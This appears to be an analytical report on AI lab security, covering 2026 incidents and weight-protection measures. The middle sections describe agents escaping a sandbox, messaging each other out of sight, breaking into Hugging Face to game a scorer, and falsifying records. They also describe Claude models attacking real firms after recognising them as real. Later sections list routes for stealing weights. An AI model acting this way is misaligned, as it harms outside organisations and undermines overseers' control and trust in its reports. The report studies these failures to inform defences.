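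The premise about serious harm is the weakest. A rival who steals a model to sell a cheaper chatbot has commercial reasons to keep its outputs inoffensive. If the model has no dangerous skill, the lab loses a great deal of money but the public suffers very little harm. The premise is much stronger for a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself, because criminals and spies have an obvious use for it.

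If someone copies a lab's model weights, the lab cannot undo the loss, because it has no way to recall the copy. It can often undo other losses. For example, it can cancel a stolen password or reverse a change to a chatbot's instructions within hours, although some harm may already have happened.

The argument therefore works for the weights of a highly capable model, but not for every model. A thief can remove the restraints that filters and training place on a model, but theft alone doesn't make a model dangerous if it isn't capable of much harm. An open-weight model that lacks dangerous abilities can still be acceptably safe.

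The argument also doesn't imply that a lab should spend on security first and safety later. Lin and colleagues describe how security also depends on safety, since a flaw in a model's behaviour can become a security risk. For example, a model that is too trusting may follow an attacker's instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI's models caused a much larger security failure without an outside attacker.

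### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

An agent is a model connected to software that lets it run programs and take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit flaws in software. To measure the most its models could do, it switched off the safeguards that its customers' versions have and relied on a sandbox, a closed computing environment, to contain the agents.

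According to OpenAI's technical report, agents escaped the sandbox and reached the public internet on 8 July, where they found login details that other people had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the working systems of Hugging Face, the public hub for AI models. They ran their own commands on 41 of the processes that serve its datasets, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never intended to release, while others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

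#### What the agents did

Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another independent research group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

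Broken test questions gave the agents a reason to cheat. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed with one another. METR concluded that agents with impossible tasks were looking for a general way to fool the automated scorer, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they assumed that the scorer would check how they had got them, which OpenAI had not built it to do.

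OpenAI's own report describes the motive more simply, as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR's account is more detailed and draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, but its investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. In both accounts the agents were cheating on a test, and neither describes a wider plan against Hugging Face.

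METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. Around 7% of the transcripts it examined contained falsified records of what an agent had done. These were small trials aimed at the automated scorer, not at human reviewers, though METR couldn't rule out having missed subtler ones.

OpenAI traced part of this conduct to training tasks that did not work as intended, where models sometimes earned a reward by going around the obstacle. In one of the training runs behind the research model, OpenAI found that this out-of-bounds probing became more common as training went on. A perfect sandbox would have protected Hugging Face, but the model would still have had these tendencies.

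#### How the isolation failed

Warning signs had already appeared in the sandbox. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service. An internal team noticed some of this, as well as internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

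About a week later, the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the route it knew about and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet by another route. The managers in charge of incident response had not yet understood that the agents were communicating with one another.

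Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The dates support Axios' account, because by 5 July OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over an internal system, and it resumed the tests two days later.

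Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI didn't find evidence that the intruder might be its own agents until 20 July, the day after one of its security tools raised an alert that looked unrelated.

That alert came from a break-in at OpenAI itself. On 19 July, in a separate test run, agents using a different internal model gained wide control of part of the company's research infrastructure. They read 956 stored credentials, including some for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. METR cannot confirm this part of the account because its terms excluded the breach of OpenAI's systems and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards.

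OpenAI now uses a system that monitors models' written reasoning, and says the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. The company made this estimate after learning exactly what to look for, but it is still plausible because the agents wrote quite openly about their cheating.

#### Who was the intruder?

Hugging Face had not allowed anyone to enter those systems, so from its side this was an intrusion and a theft of data, even though the intruder was software.

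From OpenAI's side, the agents looked more like insiders. The company had started them and given them a shared login for the internal service, which they used for their messages. But permission to download a software package from a service doesn't include permission to take control of the service. Reading the 956 credentials was also a loss of confidentiality, even though the credentials apparently stayed within systems and software that OpenAI ran.

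The intent test does not clearly classify this episode. OpenAI calls the models' actions unintended, and no person there seems to have wanted Hugging Face hacked, which would make the episode an accident and so a matter of safety. Yet the agents adapted to each defence they met, and in Lin and colleagues' example this kind of adaptation distinguishes attackers from noise. Lin and colleagues list hackers, criminals, states and malicious insiders as possible adversaries, and they place misaligned objectives under safety. A model that acts as an attacker fits both descriptions.

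The incident was a failure of both safety and security, because the harm to Hugging Face required both bad conduct by the models and a sandbox that failed to contain them. The models would not have attacked Hugging Face if they had stayed within their task, even in the same leaky sandbox, and they would probably have tried and failed if the sandbox had held.

When OpenAI (2026) first announced the episode on 21 July, it filed the notice under "Security" and called the episode a "security incident". By 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) also described the models' actions as "misaligned" with their assigned tasks. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories". The company plans to write rules for which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond and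 who may halt a test. It doesn't claim that confusion over categories caused the missed warnings. But the staff who examined the alert in June treated an agent's misconduct as something that didn't require stopping the test, and clearer rules might have led them to a different decision.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look through its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations without permission.

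The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden data. Irregular, an outside company, provided the test environment. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Each of the three models involved behaved differently:

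- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In four runs it obtained credentials and access to a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In all four it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company whose credentials it then took and used. Early in the run it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then talked itself back into believing in the simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
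- An unnamed research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July. For about three months neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed that the test machines were online. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review and told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Before then it had generally checked only a sample of test transcripts afterwards, although it watched some high-risk tests as they ran.

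In this case, the isolation failed before any model acted. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to defeat a barrier to get out, and they exceeded the bounds of their task even inside the sandbox. Claude's first steps would have been acceptable in a sealed environment, because its assignment was to attack the target. Its conduct became a safety failure as evidence mounted that the target was real.

In its first account, in July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs a model during a test. That is fair for the research model's run and partly fair for Mythos 5, but hard to accept for Opus 4.7, which continued in all four runs after recognising that the company was real. In two of those runs it decided that the company must be part of the exercise, though Anthropic had not told it that.

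A month later Anthropic gave a more balanced explanation. It blamed "a failure of operational security" and two problems in the models' behaviour: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets new evidence to keep believing what suits its task, and a willingness to take harmful actions for a narrow goal. It also admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

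The August post also says that Anthropic's internal security was "not a contributing factor". This fits with admitting an operational security failure only if "internal security" means the protection of Anthropic's own network. No Claude model broke into that network, and the test machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems. But Anthropic chose the tests, wrote the instructions and supplied models without their usual safeguards. It was also responsible for checking that the test environment was closed, regardless of where the machines were located.

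Anthropic finds it somewhat encouraging that its newest model was the one that stopped. It rightly warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison, since the models faced different scenarios and evidence. The British institute's August test was discouraging, at least for Mythos 5. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it still took actions they had not authorised, so an accidentally open connection cannot have been the cause.

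An experiment by Anthropic offers better evidence about conduct alone. The company deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed environments where it could earn a reward by cheating. It then tested the model in simulations where another model made up the result of every action, so no real system was at risk. The trained model tended to break out of the simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. It misbehaved more than the same model before that training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. This supports the view that training can produce such behaviour whether or not a sandbox later fails, though Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating in training was the only cause of its incidents.

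Anthropic now asks outside testers to prepare for both kinds of failure. They must verify that the environment is closed before each test and monitor runs as they happen. Ideally, they also confirm that the task has a solution. Testers must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and avoid claims like "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open, the claim would mislead the model, but the instruction would still apply.

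## Accidental publication and release review

In late March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published its own files twice, once through its website and once in a routine software update. This was shortly before the first incident in which a misconfigured test let its models reach the internet through an open connection.

Release review is the set of checks that a package, document or model must pass before it leaves the organisation. For a software update or a web page, much of this is dull work, in which a person or program compares exactly what is about to become public with what the lab meant to publish.

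### How internal material gets out

Developers install Claude Code on their own computers, where it sends their requests to a Claude model and carries out the edits and commands that the model returns. Its programmers write it in TypeScript, a programming language that people can read fairly easily, especially with the explanatory comments programmers add. Before releasing a new version, they run a bundler, a tool that combines the source files and shrinks them, mostly by removing comments and replacing descriptive names with very short ones. The resulting code runs normally but is hard for people to read. To help programmers trace crashes, the bundler can also write a source map, a debugging file that links each piece of the shrunken code to its original source line and may contain the full text of the source.

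A packaging tool then gathers the files into one archive. Someone with publishing credentials, or a script that has them, uploads the archive to a registry, a public store from which people download software. Claude Code uses npm, the main registry for programs of this kind.

Internal material can escape at each step. Instructions written into the program remain after minification, whether or not the build produces a source map. The build may produce an unintended source map, and the packaging tool may then include it in the release. As NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* explains, npm includes whatever the developer has not excluded. After the upload, the lab no longer controls who has a copy.

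A writer drafts a web article in a content management system, the software that stores a website's text and pictures, and uploads any images or PDFs. An editor approves the article and marks it as published, and the web server then fetches the text and builds the page that visitors see. Strangers may have been able to read the material for weeks before that page appears. An uploaded file can get its own web address as soon as it arrives, even if no page links to it. People may also be able to retrieve material by querying the content system directly. If the lab deletes the article, earlier versions may stay in storage.

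### The unpublished website files

On 26 March 2026, Fortune told Anthropic that anyone could search and download a store of Anthropic's unpublished material. The store held close to 3,000 files linked to the company's blog, according to *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026). The count came from Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge whom Fortune had asked to assess the material.

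Many of the files were unused banners, logos and pictures from old posts. One had a title that mentioned an employee's parental leave. A PDF described an invitation-only retreat for European chief executives at an English manor house, where guests would try unreleased Claude features. The most valuable item was a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. The draft described the model as the most powerful Anthropic had developed and far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. Under the draft's launch plan, organisations would get early access so that they could strengthen their software before attackers had comparable tools.

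The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes two versions of the draft that differ only in the model's name, Mythos in one and Capybara in the other. The Capybara version still says Mythos in its subtitle, which fits Anthropic's description of the files as early drafts. But the company also confirmed that it was testing such a model with selected customers, so the drafts revealed accurate information to competitors, although they gave nobody access to the model itself.

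Anthropic blamed the exposure of the drafts on "human error" in the configuration of its content management system. Security specialists told Nolan that the system made uploaded files public by default and usually gave each one a web address, unless the user changed a setting. iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, a more detailed reconstruction by an outsider who tested the system himself, reports that Anthropic kept its website's content in a commercial service called Sanity. By default, Sanity lets anyone read a project's published content without logging in. Anthropic had left this feature on, although its website did not need it.

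These explanations probably cover different parts of the store, since the specialists were describing images, PDFs and audio files, while iter.ca was describing the text of articles. The reconstruction also includes a guess that someone at Anthropic had marked the Mythos draft as published inside Sanity without yet setting up a web page to show it. That would explain why the draft was readable but absent from the website. Its record gave 13 March as the date it was created and last edited, so it may have been publicly readable for nearly two weeks.

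"Human error" is therefore an accurate explanation but not a very informative one. One person forgetting a setting might expose one file, but when close to 3,000 are exposed, the more likely fault is that staff had to remember to make files private and nobody had checked what outsiders could see.

The first repair was also incomplete. Anthropic closed off the public search and deleted the Mythos draft, but Sanity keeps old revisions, so iter.ca's author could still read the deleted text by requesting an earlier version. The author emailed Anthropic at 10 p.m. on 26 March and got a reply nine minutes later. By the next morning Anthropic had switched off all access without a login, which it could have done at the start.

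### The source map in Claude Code 2.1.88

Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on 30 March, according to *Inside Claude Code*. On 31 March a security researcher, Chaofan Shou, announced on X that the package contained a source map. Anyone could use it to obtain about 512,000 lines of TypeScript in some 1,900 files.

Accounts disagree about where the source code was. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the source map pointed to a zip archive of the code on Anthropic's cloud storage. The security company Trend Micro reports that the map itself contained the code, in a field meant for that purpose. NodeSource, drawing on The Register, says that both were true, which is the most plausible reading. The map was 59.8 megabytes, according to AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026), which is large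 for a file that only points to another one. If both are true, Anthropic made two mistakes. It shipped a debugging file, and it left an archive of its source code publicly downloadable, which fixing the package alone would not have corrected.

The accounts also differ over why the source map was published. Anthropic builds Claude Code with Bun, a set of programming tools that it owns. NodeSource points to an unfixed bug in Bun, though it still holds the people in charge of the release responsible. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, denied any connection, saying that the bug affects a server used in developing web pages, while Claude Code runs in a text terminal and does not use that server. Sumner has a stake in the answer, but his reason is specific enough for a knowledgeable critic to check. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* reports that Bun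 writes source maps unless someone turns them off, so the leak could have happened without a bug.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, explained that the release process had "a few manual steps" and that his team had not done one of them correctly, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Code Claude Leak Revealed At Least 8 Unreleased Features*. He did not say which step. Trend Micro states that the list of files to leave out of the package did not include source maps, while AkitaOnRails thinks the cause was either that or a failure to turn off source maps during the build. Cherny's account is consistent with Anthropic's claim that nobody had bypassed its normal safeguards, because a safeguard that relies on a person remembering a step can fail without anyone bypassing it.

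#### What the code revealed

The leak contained the instructions that Claude Code gives the model, the design of roughly 40 tools with their permission checks, internal codenames and some data on how internal models had performed. It included no model weights and, according to Anthropic, no sensitive customer data or credentials. The unreleased features in the leak included an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user is away. AkitaOnRails counted 44 switches for functions that were built but not yet available, while an entrepreneur cited by NDTV listed at least eight features. These counts need not conflict, because one feature can have several switches. Cherny said that 90% of the team's experiments never ship, so competitors who treated these features as a product plan may have learned less than they thought.

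The leak exposed the comments, names and structure that explain why the programmers did what they did, which the shrunken version of Claude Code lacks. It also seems to have shown outsiders the code for unreleased features for the first time, because AkitaOnRails found that the build strips out code for functions that are switched off for the public. Some developers still thought that the leak hardly mattered. One commenter quoted by InfoQ argued that the whole program was already available in its shrunken form, and that anyone who really wanted its instructions could have read them there. This is partly right, as outsiders had taken Claude Code apart before.

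The published code included a precaution against leaks called "Undercover Mode". When Anthropic's employees use Claude Code on public projects, this feature instructs the model not to mention codenames, unreleased version numbers or internal projects. Anthropic had considered the risk of a model revealing a codename in a comment, but a packaging mistake published the codenames with the rest of the code.

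#### The earlier leak

The early version of Claude Code whose source leaked in February 2025 also showed how the tool connected to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Nolan. Anthropic withdrew that version. Axios counts the March 2026 leak as the second in just over a year. InfoQ calls it "reportedly the third instance" and refers to earlier versions from 2025 that contained source maps. At least one earlier leak is well supported, but InfoQ gives no exact dates, so the extra instance may be a separate leak or another version from the same episode.

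That history weakens one of the company's explanations. Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, attributed the leak to "process errors" and connected it with the product's very rapid release cycle. Haste could explain why someone missed a step in March 2026, but not why the release still depended on a person getting that step right more than a year after a similar leak.

### Why withdrawal came too late

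Anthropic removed version 2.1.88 from npm, but developers had copied the code to the code-sharing site GitHub within hours of Shou's post. *Inside Claude Code* reports more than 40,000 forks (users' copies of someone else's project) by the time Anthropic removed the package. The Hacker News found the code in a public project with 82,000 forks. These figures vary by day and project, and they don't show how many people read the code, since forking takes one click. The number of copies matters little for confidentiality, because a single complete copy gives a competitor all the code.

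Anthropic then sent GitHub a copyright takedown notice, in which it said that most or all forks of the main copy infringed its rights, and GitHub blocked the entire network of 8,100 projects. The next day Anthropic asked GitHub to restore about 8,000 of them, all except one project and 96 forks.

Meanwhile a student developer, Sigrid Jin, had produced Claw-Code, a rewrite of the tool's core design in another programming language, with help from OpenAI's coding model Codex. Its creators say that it contains no Anthropic files, according to heise's *Claude Code Leak*. Copyright protects a program's text but not the ideas behind it, so a rewrite is much harder to remove than a copy, though it isn't necessarily lawful. In a traditional "clean room" rewrite, one group studies the original and describes it, and a second group that has never seen it works only from that description. AkitaOnRails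 points out that Claw-Code's own documentation describes direct study of the leaked code, so it does not meet that standard. Whatever a court might decide about Claw-Code, takedowns can't undo what people have already learned from reading the leaked code.

The leak also put outsiders at risk. The security company Zscaler found that criminals had set up GitHub pages that claimed to offer the leaked code but installed data-stealing programs instead. The real code named five internal packages that did not exist on npm, so an attacker could have registered those names and used them to deliver malicious software to people trying to build the leaked program. Somebody registered the names within days. The Hacker News first reported this as the start of an attack, then added that Anthropic itself appeared to have reserved them as a precaution.

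The same thing happened on a smaller scale with the website drafts. Before Anthropic deleted the Mythos announcement, Fortune had reviewed it and someone else had saved an archived copy.

### Matching controls to steps

A lab can't reliably reverse a publication, so the useful controls are those applied beforehand. Each control guards a particular step and works only at that step.

Making files private by default would have prevented most of the website exposure. Staff would still forget to change settings, but the result would be a picture missing from a blog post, which somebody would notice and fix. When files are public by default, a forgotten setting exposes a file while everything appears to work. Making cloud storage private by default would also have blocked access to the zip archive, but it would not have protected code already contained in a source map.

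For the package, the corresponding control is a list of the files that may be included, so that an unexpected source map is left out. npm also accepts a list of files to exclude, but a developer who uses one has to foresee every kind of file that might turn up. The list of permitted files has to name individual files, or at least file types. If it permits a whole folder and the bundler writes its source map there, the map will still be published. A bundler can also embed the map in the program file itself, and a list of file names can't prevent that.

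Automatically inspecting the finished package covers these gaps. npm has a command that shows what a package will contain without publishing it, and NodeSource estimates that this check takes about ten seconds. A script could run the command before every upload and stop the release if it found a source map, an internal codename or a sudden jump in size. The script should examine the finished archive, not the settings that produced it, because the error was in the settings. For a website, the equivalent is a program that regularly tries to open unpublished drafts from outside, without logging in.

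Approval by a second person is better suited to questions that a script can't settle, such as whether an announcement is ready. It would have done little to protect the website files, since nobody realized they were publishing them. It would have caught the source map only if the second person had looked at the package. Software reviewers usually read the changes to the source code, which wasn't the problem in this case. Frequent releases also make it more likely that approvers will stop paying attention at some point.

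Cherny said the remedy was to go faster, with "more automation" and Claude checking the results, rather than to add more process, according to Futurism's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language*. He also called the error an honest mistake and said nobody had lost their job over it. He is right that a machine should do the mechanical part, but a rule such as "no source maps in the package" needs no judgement, and a few lines of ordinary code will apply it the same way every time. A language model is more useful as an extra check for problems that nobody thought to write a rule about. Cherny said the team had already made some improvements, but his public posts don't describe them in enough detail to show whether a rule-based check now blocks the upload.

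The remaining controls concern who can publish. Restricted publishing credentials limit the people and programs that can upload a package under the lab's name. A signed record of origin identifies the source code and build system that produced a package, and is protected against forgery. Neither would have prevented the March leaks, because authorised people made both mistakes, and a signed record would have confirmed that the leaking package came from Anthropic.

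| Control | Step it guards | Website files | Source map | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private by default | Uploading and storing files | Would have prevented most of it | Would have closed the zip archive only | No help |
| List of permitted files | Packaging | Does not apply | Yes, if the list is narrow enough | Stops added files, not altered ones |
| Automatic inspection | Just before upload | Yes, if it tests access from outside | Yes | Only if the change breaks a known rule |
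| Second-person approval | Before something goes live | Unlikely | Only if the approver examines the package | Yes, if nobody can skip it |
| Restricted credentials | Upload | No help | No help | Stops people who lack the credentials |
| Signed record of origin | Installation by the user | No help | No help | Reveals a package from the wrong source, if someone checks |

### When someone changes what the lab publishes

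An unrelated attack on the day of the Claude Code leak showed why the last two controls matter. Claude Code relies on axios, a free software library unrelated to the news outlet Axios. For about three hours on 31 March, npm distributed versions of the library that contained a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely. The attacker was able to publish them under the library's own name. InfoQ warned that anyone who installed or updated Claude Code through npm during those hours may have received the malicious program. Even a perfect inspection of Anthropic's own package would have left its customers at risk, because npm also fetches the libraries that a program depends on.

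A lab's instructions to its model need the same protection as its code, as a case at xAI had shown a year earlier. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of X asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation) at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI said that this violated its policies and that whoever made the change had circumvented its review process for prompts.

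According to xAI, a limit on access failed first. Nobody had retrained Grok, and it was following instructions as its developers had built it to do. Users still saw harmful output, which looked to them like a fault in the model. The only public account of how this happened comes from xAI, which did not name the person responsible.

xAI already had a review process, and somebody got round it. For a second person's approval to work here, the software has to refuse any change that lacks it, whoever is asking and at whatever hour. xAI promised extra checks so that employees could no longer alter the prompt without review. It also set up a monitoring team to work around the clock, which would shorten such an incident but not prevent it.

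xAI also began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that outsiders could examine them. Anthropic had lost control of similar material when Claude Code's instructions leaked, while xAI gave its own away as a safeguard. Each lab decides for itself whether its prompts are secret, which is why the same kind of text can be a leak at one and a public record at the other. Publication helps with integrity only if the published text is the text that Grok actually receives. Readers on GitHub can't verify that for themselves, and a signed record linking the public file to the running system would give them better grounds for trusting it.

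### Reviewing a package and reviewing a model

Labs also review models before release, which is a different job from checking for accidental publication. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story based on the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

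A package review checks which files a release contains. Each file, such as a source map, is either present or absent, so a script can compare the full list with another list in seconds. A model review assesses how a system will behave, which can't be determined from a list of files. Testers have to sample its behaviour in situations they have thought of, then judge whether the results are good enough for situations they haven't. They typically find that a model does not respect its limits reliably. It might respect them in most runs and break them in a few, and someone has to decide how many failures are too many.

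The repairs also differ. Anthropic could issue a new version of Claude Code without the map almost at once, but that could not undo the disclosure. To make a model stay within its limits, a lab may have to retrain it or add outside restrictions and then test it again, and the problem may still remain. But OpenAI found its problem before release, so it could still hold the model back.

Passing one review is therefore no evidence of passing the other. GPT-6.1 Astra would have overstepped its limits just as often if its package had been flawless, with every file on the permitted list and a valid signature. Even if every Claude model had passed every behavioural test in March 2026, version 2.1.88 would still have contained the source map, because tests of a model's answers don't cover the files around it. In the Grok case, once someone changed the model's instructions, any assessment xAI had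 made under the old ones was no longer a good guide to its behaviour.

A security failure can make safety test results less dependable. Straiker, an AI security company quoted by The Hacker News, argued that attackers could study the leaked code to see how Claude Code handles long sessions, then design malicious instructions that would survive when it condenses earlier material. That is a reasonable concern, though Straiker was describing a possible attack, not one it had seen. If the safety tests assumed that attackers didn't know the defences in such detail, Anthropic would have had reason to repeat some of those tests after the leak, even though the models hadn't changed.

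A decision to shelve a model also binds only the lab that makes it, and would not stop a thief who copied the weights.

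## Protecting model weights from theft

A lab can cut off someone who misuses its service, but not someone who has a copy of the model's weights. In April 2026 an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labelling companies who had exploited a flaw to get an access key. They used models outside their assigned work, and the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. For about two weeks that model was available by this route without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took any weights. If the contractors had copied them, they could have kept using the model after Anthropic closed the route.

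Unlike most valuable secrets, the weights of a model that a company sells can't be locked away, because the model uses them to calculate every answer. Copies sit in the memory of many machines at once, and those machines have to exchange data with the public. RAND lists five settings in which a lab has to protect weights: training, research on trained models, internal use, the service offered to the public, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises.

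RAND considers model weights easier to protect than architecture or training data, though still difficult, because the files are large and few people need direct access to them. Frontier models take up terabytes, so copying one takes time and the lab can watch for the transfer. The trillion or so numbers in a model are also too many to memorise, whereas an engineer can memorise its architecture. Researchers can run or adjust a model through software without getting a copy of the file.

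### Thirty-eight routes to one file

RAND's 2024 study lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that could bring a thief closer to the weights, and groups them into nine categories. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real organisations.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw for which the lab has not installed the fix |
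| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in the login software itself |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploiting a flaw in machine-learning software |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from hardware |
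| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a malicious device, or at the extreme a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with software or equipment that the lab buys |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or extorting an employee |

RAND (2024) scored each attack method from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, with help from the experts it interviewed. A score estimates how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. For instance, an amateur is given less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software, and the most capable state more than 80%. A successful operation only brings the attacker a step closer to the weights, so the scores don't estimate the chance of stealing a model. They are also a poor guide to the risk at a lab with much stronger defences.

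Eight of the methods are probably infeasible for amateurs, criminals and ordinary insiders but feasible for states, so a lab that plans only for criminals could overlook them. Other methods are cheaper than many security specialists realise. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. It also describes how the breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years.

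These examples support RAND's main practical conclusion that strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. Strong encryption on a lab's servers does not protect a second copy of the weights on a laptop. This risk remained in May 2025, when Thiergart said in the conference talk *Security* that researchers' hardware and laptops sometimes held weights. She expected labs to scale this back.

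### What each security level adds

RAND's five security levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 must also have everything in SL1 and SL2. The table lists the main protections each level adds for weights. A "layer" is a defence that should still hold if another fails.

| Level | Main additions | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Access controls and logs; encryption where practical; standard commercial security products | Available |
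| SL2 | Weights only on servers; tracking of every copy; encryption whenever weights move; outside security reviews | Available as industry best practice |
| SL3 | Central storage; few authorised people; interfaces that resist copying; approval by several people; an insider programme; two independent layers | Mostly available, but demanding |
| SL4 | Isolated storage; limits on output built into hardware; encryption during use; four independent layers | Partly available, partly under development |
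| SL5 | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; mathematically verified hardware; eight independent layers | Several parts still need development |

The most important additions at SL3 reduce the number of ways to reach the weights. The lab first gathers its copies in a few closely monitored systems, because it can't control copies it has lost track of. It then cuts the number of people authorized to access them. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about the size of this cut. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. A hardened interface eases the conflict because researchers add much less risk if they can use a model without being able to copy it.

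An insider programme looks for employees who might misuse their access. Under SL3, the lab hires elite outside testers to attack it, gives them access to its designs and code, and has them act as insiders. Anthropic's published plans include fake weights as bait. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open them, so anyone who does has probably broken in or is misusing their access.

SL4 is meant to close a gap in ordinary encryption. A lab can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but the chip normally has to decrypt them to calculate an answer, and an intruder who controls the machine may be able to read them then. Confidential computing keeps data inside a protected part of the hardware while the chip works on it. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the right next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use. Two years later, Gekker and colleagues still ranked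 its adoption as the fourth most important priority in AI security. A tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights, which would bring labs closer to SL5, ranked eighth. The ranking suggests that people in the field consider the job unfinished, though some labs may already use confidential computing.

In May 2024, RAND recommended seven measures for labs to adopt first: fewer copies of the weights, fewer people authorised to access them, hardened interfaces, simulated attacks by outside testers, redundant defences, insider-threat programmes and confidential computing. None was in wide use, but RAND thought a lab could adopt all of them within a year. Most require money and inconvenience more than new technology, so technical limits would hardly explain why a lab still lacked the first six in late 2026.

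### Slowing the copy down

An egress limit is a cap on how much data may leave a protected system in a given time. It takes advantage of the fact that a model's weights are vastly larger than its answers. Suppose that a lab has a model with one trillion parameters, stores each as one byte, and lets 10 gigabytes a day leave the system. These numbers are hypothetical. The file is 1,000 gigabytes, and the time needed to move it is

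days = file size ÷ (daily cap × compression factor).

Without compression, a thief needs 100 days, even if he has already reached the unencrypted weights and can use the whole daily allowance. If the lab has a 1% chance of noticing him each day (also a hypothetical figure), his chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Compressing the weights shortens those 100 days. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small 1.5-billion-parameter model to about 1.15 bits per parameter. After some retraining, it had lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a standard knowledge test. Companies that compress models for everyday use need the result to run efficiently straight away, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later, far more cheaply than training a model from scratch.

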